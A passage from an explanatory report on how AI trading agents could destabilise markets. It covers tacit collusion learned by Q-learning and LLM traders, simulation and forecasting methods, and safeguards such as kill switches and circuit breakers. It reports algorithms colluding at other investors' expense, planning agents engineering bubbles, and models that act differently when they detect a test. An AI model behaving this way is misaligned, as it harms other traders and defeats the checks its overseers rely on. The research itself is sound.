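Two kinds of agent can also cause trouble that neither would cause alone, as in the loop between the execution algorithm and the fast traders in the Flash Crash. Market ecology studies such combinations by treating each trading strategy like a biological species and the money invested in it like the species' population. Scholl, Calinescu and Farmer (2020), in *How Market Ecology Explains Market Malfunction*, simulated a market of value investors, trend followers and "noise traders" who act mostly at random. The money invested in each strategy grew or shrank with its profits and losses.

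The same three strategies produced both calm and turbulent markets, depending on how much money was invested in each. For most divisions of money among them, volatility was low and nearly constant. It rose abruptly when trend followers had a lot of money and value investors had little. In a simulated run of 200 years, the amounts invested in the three strategies explained 79% of the variation in volatility. The worst episodes came when value investors suddenly lost much of their money while trend followers were still rich.

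In this simulation, value investors could borrow heavily, with a leverage limit of 8, while the other two types of trader could not borrow. This probably contributed to the value investors' sudden losses. The danger therefore arose because the strategy that steadied prices could lose its money much faster than the one that destabilised them, not simply because the strategies differed.

On average, competition would bring the market to a point where all three strategies earn the same, but luck affects profits so much that this takes centuries. Scholl and colleagues calculate that an investor would need about 400 years of results to be reasonably sure that a strategy earns 20% more for its risk than a typical share index. Until then, money can keep flowing to whichever strategy has been lucky and return the market to turbulent mixtures of strategies.

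Real markets have far more than three strategies, and testing the theory requires data on who traded with whom, which researchers rarely have. An earlier paper, *The virtues and vices of equilibrium and the future of financial economics* (2008), suggested that "the proper diversity" of strategies may be critical for stability. In the simulation, "proper" means more exactly that enough money follows the strategies that buy when others sell.

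### Which differences help

The earlier model of stop-loss sales shows how several kinds of difference work. Its feedback gain, the further price fall that each unit of price fall sets off, was

g = k × (N/D − b)

Different risk rules widen D, the range of the N traders' limits. Different timing can lower k, the price impact of one sale, because new bids arrive between sales. Different objectives raise b, the amount that value traders buy as the price falls. The traders' choice of AI model doesn't appear in the formula, so it matters only if it changes one of these quantities.

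In the earlier example, a 1% shock led to a 2% fall when 500 traders' limits were spread between 0 and 10%. If the limits are spread between 0 and 5% instead, the gain is 1 and the same shock leads to a 6% fall. In both cases, each trader could use a different model.

In Kohli's results, how well a measure reduced market-wide selling depended on what triggered the selling. When every agent had a volatility target, giving them different settings reduced selling by 65%. Spreading their orders over five days reduced it by only 19%, because all the agents still observed the same rise in volatility. When every agent instead sold after a large loss, spreading orders over five days reduced selling by 34%. Giving the agents different settings made no clear difference, because clients held different portfolios and so already reached their loss limits at different times.

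| What differs between agents | Where it helps | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Models | One provider's model is faulty or under attack | All models receive the same false news, or separate risk rules force the sales |
| Objectives | Sellers need someone who wants to buy | The buyers run out of money, or the different strategies amplify one another |
| Timing | Many large orders would otherwise arrive at once | The reason to sell is still there when the later orders arrive |
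| Risk rules | Agents would otherwise all sell at the same level of volatility | Traders sell because of a shared forecast, not a risk limit |

*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that a system may be less diverse than its number of providers or model families suggests, and recommends measuring how the models behave and whether they fail together. For a market, that would mean checking whether agents, including those from unconnected firms, sell at the same prices and on the same days.

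## Can trading algorithms learn to collude without being told to?

Algorithms that act alike can also make extra money at other traders' expense. In tacit collusion, competitors all profit by competing less, without any agreement or communication. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, found it among Q-learning programs that set the prices of competing products. The programs learned to keep prices high and to punish a rival that undercut them. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, forced one such program to cut its price for a single period. Its rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the first program lost money overall.

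Sellers of products can see each other's prices, but speculators see only a market price that mixes their rivals' orders with everyone else's. This should make it harder to detect when a rival cheats on a collusive arrangement. Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, tested whether collusion can arise anyway.

### Two speculators and a market maker

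In the simulation, a new asset trades in each period and pays out at the end of it, like an option on its last day. Two speculators know in advance what it will pay. Noise traders buy or sell at random. Another group of investors ignores news, buying when the price is below its long-run average and selling when it is above. A market maker sets the price based on the combined orders of the speculators and noise traders, using what it has learned from past data. Each speculator is a Q-learning program that receives the asset's current value and the previous period's value and price, but not the other speculator's orders.

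Suppose the price starts at $50, the asset will pay $51.20, and every 100 shares bought raise the price by 10 cents. If each speculator buys 400 shares, the price rises to $50.80 and each makes 40 cents a share, or $160. If they buy 300 each, the price rises only to $50.60 and each makes $180.

| A speculator's order | Its profit if the other buys 300 | Its profit if the other buys 400 |
|---|---|---|
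| 300 shares | $180 | $150 |
| 400 shares | $200 | $160 |

Buying 400 shares earns more whatever the other speculator does, so competition leads both to buy 400. A cartel would choose 300 each. Dou and colleagues measure where the average profit π lies between these two benchmarks:

Δ = (π − competitive profit) / (cartel profit − competitive profit)

With little noise, Δ averaged about 0.75 over 1,000 runs, and the speculators earned about 10% more than they would have by competing. In the example, a Δ of 0.75 means $175 each. Even a perfect cartel of two speculators earns only an eighth more than competitors do. The investors who ignored news lost roughly what the speculators made. Collusion also made the market less liquid and its prices less informative. In the example, the price is 60 cents below the asset's true value under the cartel, compared with 40 cents under competition.

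As the researchers added noise, profits fell and then rose again. The programs traded cautiously at both the lowest and highest noise levels, but for unrelated reasons.

### A price that gives the cheat away

A speculator that buys 400 shares while the other buys 300 gains $20 and pushes the price 10 cents higher than usual. If noise traders typically move the price by only a cent, the extra 10 cents are easy to notice. If both speculators then buy 400 shares for two periods, each earns $20 less per period than under collusion, so the cheater loses $40 after gaining $20. Economists call responding to an unusual price in this way a price-trigger strategy.

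Nobody programs the strategy into the algorithms. Dou and colleagues explain how it develops during training:

1. At first both programs choose mostly at random. Large orders do well against random ones, so the programs' tables come to favour them.
2. As random choices become rarer, both programs send large orders against each other, and the entries for large orders sink.
3. After a modest price move, the entries for large orders eventually drop below those for small ones. When both programs send small orders, the next price move is modest too, so the same situation returns and the good profits confirm the choice.
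4. After a big price move, large orders remain the better choice, because the other program also trades heavily then.

A firm that inspected the finished table would find small orders after small price moves, large orders after large ones, and no mention of a rival in any entry.

To test this explanation, the researchers changed the noise traders' orders after training had ended. A change equal to 0.25% of a speculator's usual order drew no reaction on average. After changes of 2.5%, 11.5% and 15%, the speculators traded more aggressively in the next period, by about the same amount each time, so they punished cheating that had not taken place. When the speculators could not observe the previous price, Δ dropped to zero. Speculators that gave little weight to future profits also colluded less, as expected if the threat of later losses deters cheating.

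### Bad luck that never wears off

If noise traders typically move the price by a dollar, an extra 10 cents reveals nothing, so a price trigger can't work. The algorithms still earn more than the competitive profit. A Q-table with two entries shows how this can happen without any strategy.

Suppose the program counts only the current period's profit, has a learning rate of 0.1, and makes no random choices for now. The other speculator buys 400 shares at first, and both entries start at their correct values.

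| What happens | Profit | Entry for 400 shares | Entry for 300 shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | $160 | $150 |
| The program buys 400, and noise traders happen to buy 1,000 | −$240 | $120 | $150 |
| It buys 300, with no noise | $150 | $120 | $150 |
| The other speculator has also switched to 300 | $180 | $120 | $153 |
| Many similar periods later | $180 | $120 | Nearly $180 |

The noise traders' purchase raised the price by a dollar, so the program paid more than the asset was worth. The entry for 400 shares dropped below the other one, so the program stopped choosing that order and the entry never recovered. This is the hot stove effect, which also made Q-learning investors abandon sound funds in the experiment by Anand and colleagues. If the noise traders had sold 1,000 shares instead, the program would have made $560 and the entry would have risen to $200. But the program would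 then have kept buying 400 shares, and ordinary results would have brought the entry back to $160.

An unlucky one-dollar price move costs a 300-share order $300 and a 400-share order $400, so bad luck is more likely to lower the larger order's entry far enough for the program to abandon it. Once both programs have abandoned the 400-share order, each could earn $200 by placing it, but the entry in its table is still $120. Dou and colleagues call this over-pruning, or "artificial stupidity".

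When the researchers forced one speculator to trade more aggressively in the noisy market, it earned more and the other did not respond. Giving future profits more weight in the programs hardly changed the result. Tran and Yu found the same pattern in a similar market, where deviating for one period gained 23% of a period's competitive profit. Programs that counted only current profits, and so could not be deterred by later punishment, traded even less aggressively.

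Market makers can also learn to compete less. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Liquidity in Securities Markets*, Colliard, Foucault and Lovo (2025) find that Q-learning programs that quote prices to other traders learn to charge more than the competitive price. Dou and colleagues point out that these programs keep no record of past market conditions. They can't base today's quote on a rival's earlier one, so a price trigger can't explain the higher prices.

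### Algorithms that plan ahead

The speculators described so far only react to past results. In a second paper with Goldstein and Ji, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, Dou (2026) describes programs with a planning module that anticipates how today's trades will affect later prices. Their market also contains trend followers, and arbitrageurs with limited ability to correct prices.

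Suppose good news raises an asset's value from $50 to $52. The speculators buy together, the rising price attracts trend followers, and the price reaches $55. The speculators then sell, and the price returns to $52. Trend followers who bought near the top lose money.

Speculators have two reasons not to stick to such a plan. Near the top, each gains by selling before the others. If one of them spoils the plan before a bubble has formed, the others can't punish it much, because it has little to lose. The planning programs nevertheless learned to coordinate when trend following was strong, using a more complicated price trigger. Goldstein, in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, suggests that this may worry regulators more than ordinary collusion, because it makes prices more volatile as well as less informative. The result probably depends on the limits on arbitrageurs, since well-funded ones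 could profit by selling as soon as the price passed $52.

### From the simulation to real markets

Training in the first study took between 20 million and 50 billion periods. At one trade a second during US trading hours, that would take between just over three years and about 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues reply that training in a live market would be impractical anyway, and that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets first, as developers of self-driving cars do. Simulation solves the problem of time, but a firm's simulator contains only the rivals that the firm puts in it, and two programs trained separately may not collude when they trade in the same market.

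In the main experiments, both speculators learn by the same method. Dou and colleagues also tried speculators with different learning rates, and report that collusion persists across a broad range of settings. A market where firms use entirely different methods is a harder case, and theory suggests that the kind of learner matters. In the profit table above, buying 300 shares is a dominated action, meaning another action earns more whatever the rival does. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) studies learners that avoid such actions.

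Over-pruning also depends on how programs explore. In the two-entry table, about 14 tries with average luck would lift the 400-share entry back above the other, but random choices are rare late in training. The researchers allowed plenty of exploration, and each action came up at random about 1.3 million times on average. The bias remains because, at their fixed learning rate of 0.01, an entry mostly reflects the last few hundred results. A learning rate that shrank towards zero would make the entries more accurate in the long run, but Dou and colleagues argue that firms often keep it constant.

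Better feedback can remove the problem. Banchio and Mantegazza (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion*, prove that a related kind of learned collusion disappears if the market's designer gives the algorithms enough information. Tran and Yu removed over-pruning by updating the entries for orders the program had not sent, using the profit each would have made. In the example, the noise traders' purchase would then have lowered both entries to $120, and later results would have corrected both. Dou and colleagues object that such calculations need an accurate model of the market. Trading firms may have a good enough model, since they already estimate price impact to plan their orders.

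Simple Q-learning may be a poor stand-in for the systems that firms use. Dou and colleagues chose it because it is easy to interpret and many stronger methods build on it. They found that giving the programs more information about past trading strengthened price-trigger collusion, so a more capable system would not necessarily compete harder. Studies of deep reinforcement learning, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network, have mixed results. Tran and Yu cite work in which such agents set prices closer to the competitive level, while *Memory-Induced Supra-Competitive Outcomes Between Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents in Optimal Trade Execution* (2026) links profits above the competitive level to the agents' memory.

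Researchers can't yet answer this question from trading records because, as Goldstein acknowledges, they have no data on which traders use which algorithms. He argues that simulations are still credible because an algorithm, unlike a human volunteer, isn't aware of whether it is in an experiment. That is true of a Q-learning program but less so of language models, some of which recognised the well-known pricing experiment that Saxena and colleagues gave them. His argument also doesn't show whether the simulated market is realistic. Real markets usually have more than two informed traders, and in the simulations profits moved towards the competitive level as the number of speculators rose to nine. Dou and colleagues call their study a proof of concept.

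### Do language models collude?

Tran and Yu also tested LLM agents. They copied a running market, made one agent trade or price more aggressively for a single period in the copy, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. If the rival is enforcing a cartel, it should respond strongly enough to make the deviation unprofitable.

In the trading market, no language model punished a deviation unless its prompt told it to, and the models earned the competitive profit or less. Some looked collusive only because they sent orders of about the same size however liquid the market was. These orders were too large for a thin market but too small for a deep one, so in deep markets the agents appeared to be holding back together.

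Results were more mixed for language models that set product prices. GPT-5.2 matched a rival's 10% price cut in full, but it reached cartel-like prices in only two of eight runs. It mentioned price wars or retaliation in 46% of its responses. Other models also wrote about retaliating but never did, so their written reasoning was a poor guide to their behaviour.

Tran and Yu then trained a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, to set prices by reinforcement learning. When it trained against copies of itself, it learned a fixed markup close to the competitive one and didn't respond to its rival's prices. It learned to keep prices high against a rival that always copied its last price, because the rival would copy any cut and hurt its profits. It learned to match price cuts when trained against a rival that often undercut it.

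Two copies of the model trained against the price copier earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit, as did two copies of the model trained against the undercutter. In the first pair, neither copy would have responded to a price cut by the other, so either could have profited by cutting its price. In the second pair, a 10% cut led to a matching cut and lost money. That result held in only four of nine training runs, two of them narrowly, and cuts of up to 5% were still profitable. No one could detect the difference between the pairs from prices and profits alone. *AI agents in Algorithmic Electricity Markets* (2026) likewise warns that high profits can have causes other than collusion.

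These tests don't rule out collusion between more capable trading agents, because the trained models were small and Tran and Yu did not test the strongest models from most developers. Their traders also mostly could not communicate with one another. In simulated auctions by Agrawal and colleagues, direct communication between LLM sellers made collusion more likely, according to *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026). In a smaller test by Tran and Yu, traders that could exchange messages often proposed acting together, but none threatened or punished another.

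### Collusion without an agreement

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US competition law, applies to collusion in financial markets. Dou and colleagues explain that enforcers look for communication or shared intent, because people are thought to need communication to keep a cartel going. Q-learning speculators can reach a similar result without exchanging messages, and without the programs or their owners intending to collude.

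Brown (2025), in *Wharton’s Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work*, objects that this is not collusion, because collusion means having a secret agreement. Dou and colleagues use an economic definition, under which traders collude if they earn more than the competitive profit and each could gain in the short run by deviating, at the others' expense. Over-pruning meets this definition, but Dou and colleagues accept that it may not meet the stricter one used by Calvano and colleagues. Tran and Yu also reserve the word "collusion" for cases where a rival's response makes cheating unprofitable.

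Who would break the law depends on how collusion is defined. A ban based on high profits alone would cover a firm whose program had only learned to be too cautious, and perhaps firms that trade slowly to reduce price impact. A ban based on punishment would not cover over-pruning, which harms other traders in much the same way. The remedies also conflict, as Dou and colleagues warn that limiting an algorithm's memory could prevent price triggers but make over-pruning worse.

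People who have agreed to fix prices can also use algorithms to do it. *Institutional AI* (2026) notes that algorithms blur the evidence that distinguishes an agreement from similar behaviour by firms acting independently. If two firms' programs both hold back from competing, an investigator has to find out whether somebody designed them to do so or they learned to in training.

Price manipulation raises the same difficulty. Navinder Sarao's spoofing was illegal because he placed orders he intended to cancel. The planning programs in Dou's simulation raise a price and then sell to trend followers, but their owners may have asked only for profit.

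## If testing one agent is not enough, what can forecast the whole?

Firms usually test an agent in isolation by replaying recorded prices or orders. Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019), in *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, call this by far the most common method. Its weakness is that the recorded traders cannot react to the agent.

### What a replay leaves out

In a replay, the pension fund's sale of 1,200 shares uses up the same bids as before and lowers the best bid to $49.90. Then the next recorded bid arrives, perhaps at $49.99, from a trader who never saw the price fall, and the price recovers. In a live market, that trader might have bid less, and a trend follower might have sold. As *Conditional Generators for Limit Order Book Environments* (2023) explains, a replay therefore shows some price impact, but only while the agent uses up orders faster than the recording replaces them.

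Balch and colleagues compared two ways of testing how a large order affects the price. In a replay of real orders, their agent bought or sold twice the amount available at the best price. The price jumped, then drifted back towards its recorded path. They also placed a large order in a simulated market with 100 simple traders who acted partly at random, running each simulation with and without the order, using the same random numbers. In the simulated market, the price settled at a new level. That result fits existing theories of price impact better, but they could not be certain which method was more realistic, because nobody can rerun a real market without the order.

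The gap matters more for large orders. *Model-Free Passive Execution via Order-Level Shadowing* (2026) tests an execution algorithm on E-mini records with 100-contract orders. It treats ignoring the market's reaction as a mild problem when the algorithm does 4.5% of the trading, but as a strained assumption at 6.9%. The algorithm in the Flash Crash aimed for 9%, with an order for 75,000 contracts. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026) warns that a simulator that omits the user's own effect on the market "overstates profits and understates risk".

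### Markets made of simulated traders

The main alternative is an agent-based model, a simulation in which many individually programmed agents interact and researchers observe the overall result. Brian Arthur, who devised the El Farol puzzle, and four colleagues built one of the first for share trading, the Santa Fe artificial stock market, in the 1990s. Each agent had a set of forecasting rules and occasionally replaced its worst ones with variations on the better ones. The price stayed close to fundamental value when agents revised their rules rarely, but when they did so often, bubbles and crashes appeared and volatility came in clusters, as it does in real markets.

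Lux and Marchesi (1999) programmed traders who switched between following fundamental value and following the crowd. The news reaching them followed a normal distribution and had no busy or quiet periods. Price changes still had fat tails and clustered volatility, so the interaction between traders must have produced both.

These two models explain how familiar patterns could arise, but their designers knew the patterns beforehand. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005) set a harder test, in which traders place and cancel orders completely at random. Theory then gives an approximate formula for the average spread:

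spread = (μ / α) × (0.28 + 1.86 × (σδ / μ)^(3/4))

Here μ is the number of shares per minute that impatient traders buy or sell at the best available price, α is the number per minute that patient traders add to the order book at each price, σ is the typical order size, and δ is the rate at which traders cancel waiting orders. Spreads widen when impatient traders use up waiting orders faster than patient traders replace them.

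The researchers measured these rates for 11 shares on the London Stock Exchange and used them to calculate what each share's spread should be. The formula accounted for 96% of the differences in spread between the shares. The rates and spreads came from the same period, so this result does not show that the formula can forecast the future. The formula also takes the rates as given, but in a crash they change because the price is falling.

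Paddrik and colleagues (2012) recreated the Flash Crash by simulating the E-mini market with several groups of traders, each with its own trading speed and habits. They checked that prices behaved realistically on a normal day. When they added a large seller like the mutual fund company, the simulated price crashed. This shows that the official explanation could be enough to produce such a fall, but it doesn't rule out others. The researchers also built the model two years after the event, when they already knew what to include.

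### Two markets with the same record

The main weakness of agent-based models is that very different sets of traders can produce the same data. For example, one version of the stop-loss model, Market A, is the earlier case of 500 traders with limits between 0 and 10%. Another version, Market B, has 1,000 such traders, plus value traders who buy 50 blocks for each 1% fall and run out of money after buying 75. The feedback gain starts at 0.5 in both markets.

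| Outside shock | Total fall in market A | Total fall in market B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 1% |
| 0.75% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| 1% | 2% | 10.25% |

If no shock has exceeded 0.75%, the price record fits both models perfectly. Anyone who picks model A will be badly wrong about the next 1% shock. Records of who traded would help tell the models apart, because after a 0.5% shock the stop-loss traders sell 50 blocks in market A and 100 in market B. But they would not show how much money the value traders had left.

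Researchers calibrate a model by adjusting its settings until its output matches real data. Dyer and colleagues (2024), in *Black-box Bayesian inference for agent-based models*, train neural networks to infer which settings could have produced a simulation's output. This gives a range of plausible settings instead of a single best guess. With only the first three rows of the table, a good method of this kind would show that both markets remain possible, rather than single one out without enough evidence.

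Calibrated models have had some success with real forecasts. Poledna and colleagues (2023) simulated the entire Austrian economy and predicted growth and other totals about as well as standard statistical models. Those totals change slowly and have long records, but a market may have no record of the kind of crash that matters most.

### Simulators that learn from real orders

Instead of writing rules for individual traders, other researchers train neural networks on the stream of orders that reaches an exchange, much as developers train language models on text. The network then generates new orders and cancellations one at a time. Each depends on earlier orders, including those from an agent under test, so the network can react to the agent, unlike a recording of past orders.

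In *LOB-Impact Benchmark*, Nigmatulin, Li and colleagues (2026) tested five of these generators on five US shares. They first checked whether the generated orders and prices looked realistic when nobody intervened, a check that plain replay passes perfectly. Then they inserted 100 small orders on the same side of the market, about a tenth of all the orders that traded immediately. In a second run, the inserted orders consumed waiting orders in the same way but were hidden from the generator. Comparing the two runs separates the generator's learned reaction from the effect of losing those waiting orders.

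All five generators responded on all five shares, but not quite as a real market would. The square-root formula for real price impact has an exponent of 0.5. The generators' exponents ranged from 0.63 to 1.21, so an order four times as large would move the price 2.4 to 5.4 times as far, instead of twice as far. After a real large order ends, its impact shrinks to about half its peak. Nigmatulin and colleagues found no such recovery in the generators, perhaps because the networks' memory of earlier orders is too short. A forecast of forced selling based on them could therefore exaggerate the lasting fall in prices.

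Simpler simulators reproduce this recovery better because their designers build it in. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* adds a rule that makes later trades tend to go against recent ones, so the price impact of a large order partly fades. *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility II* (2025) leaves out most of the order book and models the link between order flow and price directly. Its predictions about how the two move together appear to match data on shares and futures, but the paper still calls generating realistic markets "notoriously challenging".

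A generator learns how traders responded during the months it trained on. It has no information about how they would respond to a new kind of agent, or to an order book emptier than any in its data.

### Did VPIN warn of the Flash Crash?

A warning indicator doesn't require a model of the traders. The best known is VPIN, the volume-synchronised probability of informed trading, which Easley, López de Prado and O'Hara proposed after the 2010 crash. It measures how one-sided trading is. When most trades come from sellers who accept the best bid, market makers keep buying from people who may know more than they do, and may eventually withdraw from the market.

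To calculate VPIN, an analyst divides trading into buckets of equal volume V, usually a fiftieth of a typical day's trading, and estimates how much of each bucket came from eager buyers (B) and eager sellers (S). VPIN is the average imbalance over the last n buckets, usually 50:

VPIN = Σ |Bᵢ − Sᵢ| / (n × V)

If buyers initiated trades for 300 of the 1,000 contracts in a bucket and sellers initiated trades for the other 700, the bucket's imbalance is 0.4. VPIN updates more often when trading is busy because buckets fill faster.

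Easley and colleagues reported that VPIN rose in the hours and days before the Flash Crash. They estimated buying and selling from price changes instead of classifying each trade directly, so a minute in which the price fell sharply counted mostly as selling. Andersen and Bondarenko objected that this builds volatility into the measure. In *VPIN and the Flash Crash* (2014), they found that VPIN reached its record after the crash, not before it. In later work they classified E-mini trades almost exactly, and VPIN then moved in the opposite direction to the original version. The original added nothing to forecasts of volatility once they allowed for recent volume and volatility. Easley and colleagues replied that their critics had not calculated VPIN as they had proposed.

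Wu, Bethel and colleagues (2013), at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, tested VPIN on about 100 futures contracts and found that volatility was above average after 93% of very high readings. This appears to favour VPIN, but above-average volatility is far more common than a crash. They had also compared 16,000 ways of calculating VPIN, so the best versions may have done well partly by chance. Andersen and Bondarenko's objection also still applies, because markets that are already volatile tend to stay volatile.

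Rare events are harder to forecast with any indicator. Suppose a flash crash happens on one day in 1,000, and an indicator gives an alarm on 90% of crash days and only 5% of other days. Over 10,000 days it would give 9 correct alarms and about 500 false ones.

### Asking the firms what they would do

Authorities can also ask traders how they would respond to a crisis. In its system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England (2024) gave about 50 banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and other firms the same hypothetical two-week crisis, with daily paths for around 40 prices and other market variables. Each firm reported what it would do and why. The Bank added up the answers, made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' combined actions, and asked again. In the stop-loss model, this second round is equivalent to asking firms how they would respond to the further fall caused by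 their own first sales.

The exercise revealed that requiring some funds to hold larger reserves, a sensible precaution, could start a chain of bond sales. Many UK pension schemes use liability-driven investment (LDI) funds, which hold government bonds, partly with borrowed money, to match the pensions the schemes will have to pay. After a crisis in 2022, regulators told these funds to keep larger reserves. In the scenario, the funds met their margin calls from the reserves, then asked pension schemes for money to refill them. The schemes raised some of it by selling company bonds. Other firms were selling company bonds too, and banks would buy only a limited amount, so the market risked a "jump to illiquidity". The government bond market coped, but if sales had continued, banks would soon have become unwilling to buy more.

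Many firms had also planned to borrow more cash from banks against their government bonds. The banks said they would generally not lend more at the start of such a crisis. Comparing the two sets of answers was enough to find the conflict, which no firm could have found from its own plans alone.

The Bank describes the results as hypothetical and not a forecast. They depend on firms knowing how they would act under pressure, but in October 1987 many portfolio insurers sold less than their plans required. The exercise took 17 months from launch to final report and left out the details of very fast trading. The Bank interviewed some specialist trading firms but did not include them as participants.

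### Project Logos and the problem of test behaviour

Firms may not be able to say how an LLM agent would act in a crisis. BIS's *Project Logos* (2026) is an attempt to find out by observing LLM agents as they manage portfolios in a simulated market. The BIS Innovation Hub, which develops technology for central banks, is working on it with the Bank of England and Germany's Bundesbank. Rule-based agents will face the same conditions, which should help to show whether any herding comes from the language models or would happen with ordinary investors too. The project summary also lists tests of how the agents amplify stress and of ways to change their behaviour. In late November 2026, Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) described the project as still under way, with no results to report.

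The project's value will depend on whether agents act the same way in a simulation as in a real market. Goldstein is confident that they do, because the learning algorithms in his experiments can't distinguish one from the other. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, is less sure, and in *Agents of change* (2026) she cites evidence that some models behave differently in tests than in real life.

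Project Logos will test language models, which receive more information than Goldstein's Q-learning programs. An invented company name or an oddly tidy dividend in the prompt may reveal that the market is artificial.

A model that detects signs of a test might trade more cautiously than usual, which would hide a danger, or it might imitate a textbook bubble, so the direction of the error is hard to guess. Researchers could run the same market twice, once with an obviously artificial prompt and once with realistic names and news, and compare the agents' decisions. If the decisions differ, researchers can't rely on the simulation without records of the same agents trading real money. Even if the decisions match, both versions may differ from real trading in ways that the model detects but researchers miss.

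### A date, a probability or a vulnerability

It is probably impossible to forecast the date of a crash. The fall on 6 May 2010 depended on when one company decided to sell and how many bids were waiting. A trusted public forecast would also change the result, as at El Farol. Some forced trades happen at a known time, such as those of leveraged exchange-traded funds near the close, but calculating their size requires knowing the day's fall, so the calculation can't predict that fall.

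Researchers can put a probability on events that happen often, such as small price jumps. With thousands of jumps to study, they can check whether those forecast at 10% really occur about one time in ten. Large crashes are too rare for this check. If one model gives a 2% chance of a crash each year and another gives 4%, the expected number of crashes over 50 years is one under the first model and two under the second. Traders, rules and technology will all have changed long before there are enough crashes to tell which model was better.

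The most realistic thing to forecast is a vulnerability. Such a forecast is conditional: if prices fall by a certain amount, these traders will have to sell, and buyers can absorb only so much. Analysts can check each part without waiting for a crash. On the Friday before the 1987 crash, someone who knew the portfolio insurers' formulas and how much they had already sold could have calculated that they still had at least $8 billion to sell. Judging how far those sales would move the price was harder, and economists still disagree about it.

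Such findings also go out of date. In the Bank of England's scenario, hedge funds started as net lenders of cash in the market for loans secured on government bonds, because the exercise used their positions from October 2023. During 2024 they became large net borrowers, which would make them more exposed if banks stopped lending. The Bank plans to update its findings periodically, and its *Financial Stability Report* (2025) includes another system-wide scenario, on private markets. Breeden has suggested going further and building a "digital twin" of the financial system that simulates how its participants interact. It would need current information about the trading agents as well as their owners' holdings, because a firm can replace the model behind an agent overnight without changing its holdings.

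## Which safeguards work on a whole market?

Regulators require trading firms to limit their own orders, and exchanges pause trading for everyone when prices move too far. Limits on a firm can stop a fault like Knight Capital's, because the fault shows up in that firm's orders. They help less when many small, permitted orders together cause a crash.

### Limits on a single firm

In November 2010, six months after the Flash Crash, the US SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, which covers brokers that connect themselves or their customers to an exchange. Before sending an order, the broker's system must check it against preset credit and capital limits and reject it if its price or size looks like a mistake.

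The rule was already in force when Knight's server went wrong in 2012. The SEC found that the account where the unwanted shares piled up had a $2 million limit, but that no automatic check enforced it.

The EU's equivalent, a technical standard called RTS 6, has applied since 2018. Firms must cap the price, value and volume of each order and the number of messages they send. They must also limit how many times a strategy can repeat itself before a person has to restart it, a control well suited to a failure like Knight's. Every firm must have a kill switch, which stops an agent or firm from trading and cancels its waiting orders. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) paid closer attention to these controls after the crash of May 2022, and in February 2026 it issued a briefing on the supervision of algorithmic trading.

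A kill switch can't undo trades, so the firm keeps whatever it has already bought. If the firm is a market maker, the switch also removes bids that other traders were counting on.

These limits check each order separately, so none of them would have stopped the ten sellers who emptied the order book, each of whom sold only 200 shares.

Published designs for LLM agents often lack even these basic limits. Mengxiao Wang and Nitesh Saxena reviewed 15 academic designs in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* and found none that described a way to halt trading without waiting for the language model. Seven came with code, but none enforced a stop-loss or a position limit outside the model. A broker's checks would still apply to such an agent, but they would cover only its individual orders or account.

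### Pauses and auctions for everyone

A circuit breaker is a rule that pauses trading in a security or a whole market after a large price move. US exchanges introduced market-wide breakers after the 1987 crash. They did not trigger on 6 May 2010, because the first threshold was a 10% fall in the Dow and the index fell by at most about 9%. After 2:30 p.m., even a 10% fall would not have stopped trading. The thresholds are now falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500. Reaching either of the first two pauses trading for 15 minutes, unless it happens late in the day, and reaching the third closes the market until the next day. The 7% breaker halted trading four times in March 2020.

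A separate rule, called limit up-limit down, covers individual shares and funds. For large companies, the exchange normally blocks trades more than 5% above or below the average price of the last five minutes. If that average is $50, nobody can trade below $47.50 or above $52.50. If the quoted price stays at a limit for 15 seconds, trading in that share pauses for five minutes.

A trading pause gives buyers time to send bids, which lowers the price impact of later sales. It doesn't change how many traders have to sell, so it helps little if no buyers arrive.

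Batch auctions slow trading all the time, not only after a large price move. In *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race* (2015), Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed collecting orders for a fraction of a second and then filling them at a single price. A trader would then rarely gain from being a millionth of a second faster than a rival.

In the pension fund's sale of 1,200 shares, an auction raises more than continuous trading only if new bids arrive before it. The fund received $59,947 in continuous trading. With no new bids, the auction sells all 1,200 shares at $49.90, the lowest bid needed to fill the order, and the fund gets $59,880, which is $67 less. But if somebody bids for 800 shares at $49.98 before the auction, all the shares sell at $49.98 and the fund gets $59,976. A tenth of a second is long enough for other computers to send such bids, but not for a person to find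 out why the price is falling.

### 24 August 2015

Chinese shares had fallen by more than 8% when US markets opened on 24 August 2015. Many shares on the New York Stock Exchange opened late, while exchange-traded funds that held those shares started trading on time. Market makers therefore had to value the funds with many share prices missing.

SEC staff later counted 1,278 limit up-limit down pauses that day, in 471 shares and funds. About a fifth of exchange-traded products fell by 20% or more, compared with about a twentieth of company shares. One large S&P 500 fund briefly traded 26% below its previous close, while another fund tracking the same index never fell more than about 8%.

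Pauses in the shares made the funds harder to value, and pauses in the funds stopped arbitrageurs from correcting the funds' prices. The limits also slowed recoveries. Suppose a fund worth $50 opens at $35, and its price can rise by at most 10% between five-minute pauses. Trading pauses at $38.50, $42.35 and $46.59, so the price takes at least 15 minutes to return to $50.

The late openings and a shortage of bids would have caused trouble even without the 1,278 pauses, so the number of pauses doesn't measure the harm the rule did. Sterling's crash in 2016 raised a similar problem. A pause in futures trading may have led market makers on other platforms to withdraw, since a pause designed for one product can remove the price that traders need for another.

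### China's four-day circuit breaker

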